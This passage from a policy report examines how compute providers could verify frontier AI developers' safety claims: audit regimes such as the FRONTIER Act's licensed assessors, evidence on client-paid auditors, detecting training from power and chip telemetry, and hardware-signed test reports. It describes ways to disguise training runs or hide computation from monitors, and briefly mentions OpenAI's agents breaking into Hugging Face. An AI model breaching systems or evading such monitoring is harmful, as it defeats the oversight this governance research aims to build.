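Damage to the developer's reputation could matter even more. With a 10% chance of detection, that damage would have to cost the developer about $360 million, on top of the fine and the lost service, to make the 30-day lie unprofitable. A loss that large is plausible for a company that spends billions on compute every quarter and depends on the confidence of investors and business customers, but less plausible for a little-known start-up. Well-known companies also made false Safe Harbor claims for years, apparently without much damage, so concern for reputation may do little to deter lying when the subject is technical and nobody publicizes the lie.

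Raising the chance of detection is often easier than raising the penalty. With the $91 million penalty above, raising the chance from 10% to 50% increases the expected cost as much as keeping it at 10% and raising the penalty to $455 million. The Danish letters suggest that even announcing a higher chance of an audit changes what people report. A provider could reserve the right to send an assessor at any time during the run and tell the developer how likely a visit is. It would then have to make enough visits for the figure to be believable.

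Higher penalties do little to prevent mistakes. Many of the false Safe Harbor claims had been true when first made, but companies neglected to update them, and a security chief may believe that a network is isolated when it is not. Someone who believes a statement is true does not weigh the chance of being caught in a lie. Penalties can encourage a developer to check its facts before signing, but an error that its own staff have missed will probably remain until someone outside the company checks.

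## Relying on third-party certifiers

An outside assessor can check claims that a compute provider cannot, such as whether a developer's list of safety tests is complete. The assessor reads the developer's internal records, interviews its staff and gives the provider only a signed conclusion. The developer therefore does not have to show unpublished results to a company that may sell a competing model, but the provider has to rely on work it did not supervise.

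The value of an assessor's conclusion depends on who appoints and pays the assessor, what the assessor may examine, and which standard it applies. It also depends on what the certificate states, who may rely on it, and how the assessor can withdraw it. As of December 2026, nobody runs such a certification scheme for compute providers, but legislators have drafted many of these terms and AI companies have begun to try some.

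### Two kinds of review in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed design. It would require a yearly compliance audit of every large developer and a deeper, ongoing assessment of every very large one. A bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026 as part of a broader plan for federal AI law (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

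In the compliance audit, an auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted records, staff and systems, but it may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The report must describe any material departures from the framework and assess the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it.

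A developer could pass this audit by faithfully following a weak framework. For very large developers, the bill therefore adds an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government. The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. Under the bill text that Trahan's office has published, the process would work as follows:

1. The assessor applies for a license from a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. It submits its methods, its staff's qualifications and the names of any subcontractors. The official must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate.
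2. The developer retains a licensed IVO and gives it access to records, staff and systems. If the developer limits that access in any important way, the IVO has to describe the limit in its report.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the official and the developer at the same time. Its lead assessor certifies that the report is accurate and that the IVO has no conflicts of interest.
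4. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any problems. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

If an IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can consider an emergency order.

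The official must revoke an IVO's license if, for example, its plan was misleading, it is no longer independent or its methods have become obsolete. The official must also revoke the license if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO shows that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives IVOs a strong reason to document the problems they find.

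Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising federal proposal so far because it leaves technical standards to assessors who can update them. This flexibility also makes the verdict harder for a provider to interpret, since two IVOs could apply different tests to similar companies.

The bill also sets an unusual standard, under which an IVO assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a considerable chance of causing a disaster could pass if its expected benefits were large enough. A provider that wanted to know only how dangerous the next model might be would have to read the findings behind the verdict, some of which the developer may have redacted.

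The bill also does not create a certificate for an individual training run. The provider would instead see the public version of a company-wide report, which could be more than six months old. If the IVO later decided that a favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the official and the developer. But the bill requires publication of only the regular reports, so a provider could keep relying on a finding that the IVO had already withdrawn. To prevent this, the provider's contract should require the developer to pass on any supplemental report.

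The bill had made little progress by September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up that month. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for outside assessment.

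Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, reports would not follow soon. If the next Congress passed it and the president signed it on March 1, 2027, the official would have until August 28 to issue the licensing rules. If the official licensed the first IVO that day, developers would have a year to retain one, and the first regular report might not arrive until about February 2029.

### Illinois and other designs

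Illinois already has a law that requires outside audits of developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds as in New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits do not start until January 1, 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer that fails to get the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. From January 2027, these developers must also file an annual disclosure statement with a state agency, so a provider could ask for the Illinois filing as well as New York's.

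The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has nearly the same rules on auditors as the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit. The developer picks the auditor, may not tie the auditor's pay to the result, and has 30 days to publish a redacted report. Illinois does not license auditors and has nothing like an IVO. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees the law as part of a shift from having companies describe their safety processes to having them demonstrate that the processes work. That is true in a limited sense, because the audits compare companies with their own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes. The median framework in SaferAI's 2025 assessment scored 18%, so a favorable audit could mean only that a company had kept modest promises.

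The Illinois audits may never begin, because the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names Illinois's SB 315 as a target of this clause.

Some AI companies have proposed an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. FINRA is stronger than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, even though its members fund it. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. An AI body without compulsory membership or a government supervisor would be much weaker. A compute provider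 could partly make up for this by refusing to serve companies that the body had expelled.

A provider also needs to know how thorough an audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second requires deeper access and a broader review of the company. The fourth is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A provider could then ask for "level 2 or above" rather than just "an audit", though the label would mean little unless assessors applied the levels consistently.

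### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six people from METR employee-like access to its internal tools and systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication. The update also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

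METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows what an outside evaluator can learn with access to a developer's staff and internal data. Over 11 weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff conducted some 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

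According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot retrace most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A compute provider that receives a redacted certificate should ask for the same two disclosures so that it can tell whether the redactions were trivial or removed the basis for the verdict.

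METR also corrected a claim in Anthropic's August risk report, in which Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two was plausible. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

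Anthropic's sentence was literally defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and METR's own range included much lower figures. A check for false statements would probably have found nothing wrong. But the sentence gave a misleading impression that only someone who had read both versions could correct. Anthropic had given METR the private version voluntarily, so this is better evidence that access works when a developer cooperates than that an assessor can catch a developer that hides things.

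OpenAI has a comparable program. In November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few months would matter to a provider because a 90-day training run could finish before the report came out.

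Independence is hard to arrange when the field is so small. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Goodfire, which will assess OpenAI, named Anthropic among its investors in 2025. The audit rules in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would not prevent these overlapping ties, because they bar financial ties only between the auditor and the company it audits. The FRONTIER Act's stricter test for IVOs might prevent them, because it requires independence from the AI industry.

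Most third-party assessment concerns models that already exist. OpenAI has had outside groups test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page includes an article titled "We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments", which suggests that such assessments are not yet routine. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to what a provider would need before a run. It assessed whole companies, using access to their most capable internal models and information about how they monitored those models. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically rather than at each release. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

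### Evidence on auditors whose clients pay them

In all of these arrangements, the developer chooses its own examiner. An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much that can distort the results. Gujarat required certain plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and sent the readings to the state regulator. A plant that disliked the readings could switch to another auditor.

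Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years. For those plants:

- the researchers assigned the auditor at random;
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund;
- other technicians returned to some plants unannounced and repeated the measurements;
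- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the incentives mattered more than who the auditors were.

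The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. The experiment introduced several changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the central fund. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

AI safeguards are harder to assess than smoke pollution. A second technician can repeat a pollution reading within days, but two competent assessors might disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, which makes a lenient judgment easier to defend. The comparison with pollution audits in Gujarat is closest when assessors check facts, such as whether the developer ran a test and what the score was.

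Competition between assessors can also encourage leniency. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013), a study of about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, found that inspection shops passed more cars when they had more rivals nearby. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent AI verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Competition may well increase the supply of assessors and improve their methods, and the risk of losing a license under the act would discourage leniency.

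A certificate can attract untrustworthy customers. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that had paid for a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with other popular sites. A service that tested sites for spam and harmful software rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Edelman argues that this happened because dubious sites had more to gain from a seal and TRUSTe's requirements were too lax to keep them out. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

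Edelman's test measured spam and harmful software, while the seal concerned privacy policies, so a site could deserve the seal and still fail his test. Visitors probably did not draw that distinction. TRUSTe also skipped some of the checks it had promised. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission found that it had failed to do the annual review of certified companies more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case.

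### Terms a provider could set

Suppose the imaginary developer from the specimen attestation wants to start training its model N-4. An assessor would have to confirm, among other things, that the chief risk officer really can stop the run and that the list of tests on the previous model is complete. The provider could set these terms:

1. The provider and the developer agree on a list of qualified assessors, and a neutral party picks one at random. The provider should not choose alone, because it may be a competitor.
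2. The developer pays a fixed fee into a separate account before the work starts. The assessor receives it whatever the verdict.
3. A second assessor repeats a small part of the work, and the first does not know in advance which part.
4. The assessor chooses which records to examine and reports any request that the developer refused.
5. The developer discloses any other assessor that began the same work and left or was dismissed. American public companies already have to report a change of auditor within four business days.
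6. If the assessor withdraws its verdict, it tells the provider directly.

The developer should also record its tests and decisions as it makes them. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without such records, oversight under the FRONTIER Act starts too late. An assessor who arrives months later and finds only a summary prepared for the audit has little to check it against.

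The certificate should name N-4, give the date and list what the assessor checked, for example: "We matched all 41 listed tests to original records, and found two further tests that the developer had not listed." It should also state the assessment's limits, such as that the assessor did not examine security at the training site. A provider's contracts staff could act on these details without judging the science, whereas a general statement such as "The developer has adequate safety practices" would be nearly useless to them.

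Some of these terms would be hard to get. A developer with several providers competing for its business could refuse random assignment, and a provider that depends on that developer for a third of its revenue might give in. The second assessor's check would be easier to get because it is cheap and lets the developer keep its choice of auditor.

### Whether there are enough assessors

METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks and addressed one main question. A full review covering five questions of that size would take about 138 person-weeks. Reviewing five developers twice a year would take about 1,400 person-weeks, or roughly 30 people working full time. At $500,000 a person, that would cost $15 million a year, about a tenth of the price of one 10^26 FLOP run.

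The main constraint is therefore staff, not money. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It is harder to find 30 people who understand frontier models well enough to question the staff who build them, and who do not work for an AI company or own shares in one. The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage of IVOs by starting the one-year deadline to retain one only when the government has licensed an IVO with room for a new client. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they are.

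There are so few assessors that random assignment might mean choosing between only two. Auditors from accounting or cybersecurity firms could be trained to check claims against records, so that specialists could concentrate on whether the tests themselves were any good.

Each assessor would also hold secrets from several developers, which would make it an attractive target. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Assessors would reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive records only at the developer's offices, as the FRONTIER Act's audit rules allow.

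### Who pays when a certificate is wrong

A compute provider that relied on a carelessly prepared certificate might have no claim against the assessor. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that an accounting firm was not liable for negligence to a lender that had relied on its audit, because the firm's contract was with the company it audited. Other states allow such claims more readily, but the provider would be safer if the certificate named the provider as a party entitled to rely on it. Assessors would charge more for that, or cap their liability.

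The FRONTIER Act would go much further in protecting assessors, making a licensed IVO immune from all claims for losses resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a model that an IVO had approved destroyed a provider's data center without injuring anyone, the provider could not sue the IVO.

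One disaster could cause damage worth thousands of times an assessor's fee, and few firms would accept the work if they had to insure against it. Immunity from liability solves this problem but also removes a reason to be careful, leaving the possible loss of a license as the main incentive. Capping liability at a multiple of the fee would keep some of the financial incentive without threatening to bankrupt the assessor.

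### One certificate for several providers

If providers accepted the same certificate, a developer that trains at three of them would need only one examination, which would save time and reveal its secrets to fewer outsiders. Developers also could not choose a provider for its lenient assessor. The providers would need a common list of questions, and a neutral body would be better placed than the providers to maintain it, since competitors that jointly decide whom to refuse may break antitrust law.

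A certificate about the developer's safety tests is equally useful at every site, but each provider would still have to check its own security, because the protection of model weights depends on the building and network where the run takes place.

When many countries accept one certifier's approval, a mistaken approval also affects all of them. In the European Union, a maker of medical devices chooses and pays one approved certifier, and every member country accepts the result. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the certifier. It usually knew about the certifier's visits in advance. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants before the French authorities stopped their sale in 2010. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled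 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the devices, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong.

Providers that agree to accept the same certificate for N-4 should therefore share the cost of checking it. They could split the second assessor's fee, and each could compare the certificate with records from its own machines. For example, if the certificate stated that the developer had paused training for two days to test a saved copy of the model, the provider's records should show whether the chips stopped.

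## What a provider can observe of a training run

A compute provider can tell whether a customer's chips have stopped, because it supplies their power and network connections. It can also tell how many chips the customer has, how long the customer has used them and roughly how heavily, but not what they are computing. Heim and colleagues describe five categories of data that might help a provider.

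| Data | What it reveals | Do providers already collect it? | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as names, addresses and payment data | Who is renting the chips | Yes | Customers can falsify much of it |
| Billing records: type of chip, number and hours | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes | Customers can hardly alter it |
| Cluster measurements, such as power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips are working together, and in what pattern | Yes, for maintenance | Customers can change the pattern, probably at some cost in speed |
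| Measurements inside each machine (node), such as chip and memory activity | How much arithmetic the chips are doing | Some providers do | As for cluster measurements, and whoever controls the machine's software could falsify the readings |
| Contents of the job: code, data and settings | Which model the customer is training, on what and how | No | Providers deliberately keep themselves from seeing it |

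Providers' terms of service generally bar them from looking at customer data without permission, unless the law requires it or they need to do so to maintain the cluster. Privacy laws add further limits.

Billing records are the best starting point because the provider produces them itself, and a customer cannot train on chips it never had. The provider also owns the power meters and network switches. Readings from inside the machines are more detailed but depend on software. According to CoreWeave's *Hardware observability*, an NVIDIA monitoring tool comes installed on all of the company's servers. However, CoreWeave's *How do I monitor GPU usage per Pod?* notes that one of the company's displays of chip use leaves out jobs run through Slurm, a scheduler common in AI training. A developer that rents whole machines controls their software, so it could switch off a monitoring tool or make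 it report false figures.

Very detailed measurements of the physical signals chips give off can reveal the structure of an AI model, as shown by earlier research cited in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026). A developer whose provider sells a competing model would have good reason to object to such recordings. Hourly totals of power and chip activity would reveal far less but are enough to estimate the size of a run.

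### Recognizing training

Workload classification means inferring from usage data what kind of job a cluster is running. Heim and colleagues outline a process that a provider could follow:

1. List the hardware arrangements it offers that are large and fast enough for a frontier run.
2. Record measurements from known jobs on each of them.
3. Use these recordings to set limits by hand or to train a classifier, a program that learns to tell the kinds of job apart.
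4. Ask each customer with such hardware what it is doing, and compare the answer with the classifier's result.
5. Investigate when the two disagree or the result is uncertain.

The method can work because training uses power in a distinctive pattern. About once a second, the chips switch from calculating to exchanging results, and their power use drops by around 30%. Over hours and days, the load is steady. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as holding thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days to months, much like a large factory. When a cluster serves users, its load varies with their requests.

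*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested how well a classifier could recognize training, using data from 1,404 runs of jobs that included training language models, answering users' questions, mining cryptocurrency and processing video. The classifier used nine standard readings from each chip, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once per second. It separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. At that rate, a provider that screened 200 clusters used only for serving models would wrongly flag about six. The provider could manage that many errors if it followed each flag with a question to the customer, but not if it reported each one to a regulator.

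Measurements from outside the machine also work, and the customer's software cannot falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the once-a-second rhythm in a whole facility's power use. In simulated five-minute recordings, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large run.

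None of these experiments involved a real frontier-size cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's largest jobs ran on eight chips. Their classifier did better on jobs that used several chips, because the traffic between chips gave it more evidence, so a cluster of 32,000 chips might be even easier to classify. Reinforcement learning could be harder to classify, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which looks like serving users.

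A classifier recognizes patterns that usually accompany training, so a customer can make it less reliable by changing those patterns, for example by slowing the job down or mixing it with other work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 43% to 87% of the disguised jobs that were hardest to detect, whose designers had studied an earlier version of it. After training on examples of a disguise, it caught every job that used that disguise. Longer observation also helps. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of recordings exposed 87% of the disguised runs.

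Disguising a training run is also expensive. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would stretch a 90-day run to between 125 and about 290 days. The best disguise in the simulation did not slow the chips, but in a small experiment it took 93% more computing to train a model to the same standard. On a $139 million run, that would add about $129 million. These estimates are based on small models, and the penalties might be lower for a developer that put real effort into hiding. Still, supplying the documents would usually be cheaper than hiding the run.

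Some errors occur without any attempt to deceive. Other machinery with a regular cycle can produce power readings that resemble those of training, and batteries that even out a data center's demand to help the electricity grid can smooth out the regular swings in power that training causes. A provider can deal with the batteries more easily than an outside inspector can, because it knows where they are and can put a meter between them and the chips.

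### Estimating how much computing a job has used

Compute accounting means estimating from usage data how many FLOP a customer's job has consumed. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, based on the hardware and an assumed speed, from an empirical one, based on measurements. A provider could start with the theoretical figure and narrow it down. For the example cluster of 32,000 H100 chips, the steps might look like this:

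1. Calculate the maximum from billing records. At full speed for 90 days, the chips could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.
2. Subtract idle time. If power and network records show four days of repairs, the maximum falls to 2.4 × 10^26.
3. Multiply by the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. If readings from the chips put this at 44%, the customer used about 1.05 × 10^26.
4. Ask the developer what else to deduct. If it says that 10% of the work went on separate experiments, 9.4 × 10^25 remains for the model.

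The last deduction takes the run from just above the 10^26 threshold to just below it, and the provider has to trust what the developer reports to make it. The first three steps don't require that trust, except that the developer may control the software that reports the chips' speed.

A provider can also misread the speed, because the usual "utilization" figure measures how much of the time a chip is doing anything. A chip can show 100% utilization while performing 40% of the operations it is capable of. Readings from the circuits that do most of the arithmetic give a better estimate. The provider also has to know which number format the job uses, because a chip's peak speed depends on it.

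Power use provides a rough check on all this. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which H100 servers, which normally hold eight chips each, drew up to 8.4 kilowatts during training. The 4,000 servers in the example would draw up to about 34 megawatts, not counting cooling. If a developer falsely claimed that half of them had been idle throughout, the provider could tell from its electricity meter.

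A power meter is much less useful for counting operations exactly. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much extra work a dishonest operator could hide from such a meter. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, so the same total could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

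Measurements on A100 chips showed that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If the example cluster behaved the same way, 41% of its capacity over 90 days would be about 10^26 FLOP, enough for a second run at the threshold. Under the tightest restrictions considered, which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%, or about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

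### What 90 days of steady use would show

If a provider's records showed 32,000 linked chips running steadily for 90 days, with a pattern of activity typical of training and little external network traffic, that would be strong evidence of very large-scale training. The provider could date the start and end of the run, notice long interruptions, and estimate a reasonable range for the total compute used.

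The records would not show whether the developer trained one model or three in succession, because a pause between two runs can look like a pause for repairs. If there were three, each would have used about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the American thresholds. The records also would not show whether the model was new or a copy of one the developer had already trained elsewhere. The provider could see large files arriving, but encryption would hide whether they contained a model or training data.

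The provider would learn nothing about what the model can do, because training a harmless model and training a dangerous one of the same size could produce almost identical records.

### Comparing the records with a developer's statements

A provider can therefore check statements about the scale and timing of a run, but it needs the developer's cooperation to check statements about data, tests or internal procedures. The next table applies this distinction to statements a developer might make about its planned model, N-4.

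| Statement | What the provider's own records show | What the developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| "Training will use between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP." | The total at this site, within a margin | Usage records from any other site |
| "We will stop within 24 hours if N-4 passes a danger threshold." | When the chips stopped | The dated test result |
| "We will test a saved copy one-third of the way through." | Perhaps a pause or a change of activity at about the right time | Records of the test |
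| "We keep saved copies on an isolated network." | Connections that pass through the provider's equipment | Its own network settings and list of accounts |
| "We removed data about dangerous viruses." | Nothing | Access to the data, or proof of a search |
| "We follow our safety framework." | Nothing, apart from the timing of some steps | Internal records and interviews |

A pause in training does not show that the developer tested the model. The developer can also test without a pause, by copying a saved model to other chips and running the test there while training continues.

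### Proving a test with a signed report from the hardware

Confidential computing could let a developer prove some of the remaining facts without revealing its model. Many recent processors can encrypt an area of memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The processor also computes a fingerprint of the software that starts there, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs this fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider who checks the signature can confirm which program is running.

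A safety test could use this as follows:

1. The developer and an assessor agree on the software that will run the test, and publish its fingerprint.
2. The developer loads its model in encrypted form, and the assessor does the same with the questions. Neither can read the other's files.
3. The software runs the test inside the protected area and takes fingerprints of the model and the questions.
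4. The processor signs a statement that links those fingerprints to the score.
5. The provider checks the signature and reads the score.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working version of this, which was used to test a compressed copy of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model for general knowledge, summarizing and toxic answers. Because the protected area ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, the model produced fewer than two word fragments per second, and the test cost about 22 times as much as on an AI chip.

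Newer hardware has removed most of that cost. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested eight Nvidia B200 chips with and without protection. Well-configured protection slowed model serving by about 1% to 3%, so a developer could now run a long safety test this way at little extra cost. Protection slowed training by 10% to 13%, because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent one another. That would add 10 to 13 days and $15 million to $20 million to the example run.

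The overhead for a frontier run could be higher, because Asad and Grunseid measured only chips within one server, while the example run would depend on traffic among 4,000 chips. They work for Confidential.ai, and they assumed the protected area was secure. They also note that Nvidia's detailed profiling tools turn off in protected mode, so a provider would lose some of its own measurements in exchange for the signed reports, though its power meters would still work.

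### Proving how a model was trained

A fingerprint of the software at launch does not show what happened over the next 90 days, so researchers propose checking samples of the work. The developer saves copies of the unfinished model, along with their fingerprints, at regular intervals. Later, a checker picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and compares the result with the saved copy at the end.

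Training a large model entirely inside protected processors is often impractical, so *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) has a protected processor check random samples of the work done by faster, unprotected AI chips. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) similarly checks fine-tuning by repeating samples of the work inside protected hardware.

The samples can be fairly small. If the developer divides the example run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 100 of them, a checker who repeats 22 at random has about a 90% chance of picking at least one false interval (1 − 0.9^22). Repeating 22 intervals takes 2.2% of the run's computing, worth about $3 million.

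Finding a place to repeat the training intervals is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a data center that both sides trust. If that center had 1,000 H100s, each interval would take nearly three days and the whole check about two months. Repeating an honest run can also give slightly different results, because large clusters do not always add numbers in the same order. The checker has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat might exploit that tolerance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

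If the method worked at full scale, it could also help verify claims about training data. The developer and an assessor could agree on a program that searches the data for, say, the genetic sequences of listed viruses. The program would run in a protected area and report only whether it found any. Repeating sampled parts of the run would confirm that the developer had trained on the same data the program searched.

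### What signed reports still cannot establish

A signed report can prove that a test took place, but not that the developer disclosed every test. A developer could run ten tests and show the provider only the best result. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared uses of chips and ruling out undeclared uses as separate problems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a signed receipt for every job in a data center, and the receipts would have to add up to the center's total capacity. A compute provider could supply the total for its own site, but the developer might have run an undisclosed test elsewhere.

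A provider also can't use signed reports to check claims about people, such as whether the chief risk officer can really stop a run, so it would still need an assessor for those.

Some of the necessary technology has not been built yet. NVIDIA already sells a monitoring service that uses signed reports to confirm the integrity of its chips, but these reports do not show what job a chip is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips that keep a trustworthy count of their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

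All of these proofs also depend on the hardware resisting attack. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), protected areas are designed to withstand hostile software, but physical tampering remains a weakness. In a rented cluster, this is mainly a risk to the developer, because the provider can open the machines. The provider can be fairly confident in a signed report, since the developer controls only the software. A company that trains on its own chips has physical access to the hardware that signs its reports, so an outsider would have to guard or inspect the machines before relying on those reports.

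## Repeating the checks during training, and acting when one fails

A compute provider that checks a developer's evidence only on the first day of training can learn nothing about the new model, which does not exist yet. Two months later, the model may have abilities its predecessor lacked, the developer's security certificate may have expired, or the developer may have decided to train for another month.

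Belfield (2025) argues in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that nobody can perfectly predict a model's abilities from its computing and data, so developers should watch for surprises during training. Before the run, a developer could declare the run's dates, the computation it will use, the abilities the developer expects and how many weeks testers will have. These declarations should be consistent with each other, and the provider can compare them with what happens later. If the developer extends the run by a month but doesn't change its forecast of the model's abilities, the provider has a reason to ask why.

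The examples below use the imaginary model N-4, whose training takes 10^26 FLOP over 90 days on 32,000 chips rented for about $1.5 million a day.

### Checks by calendar, computation and event

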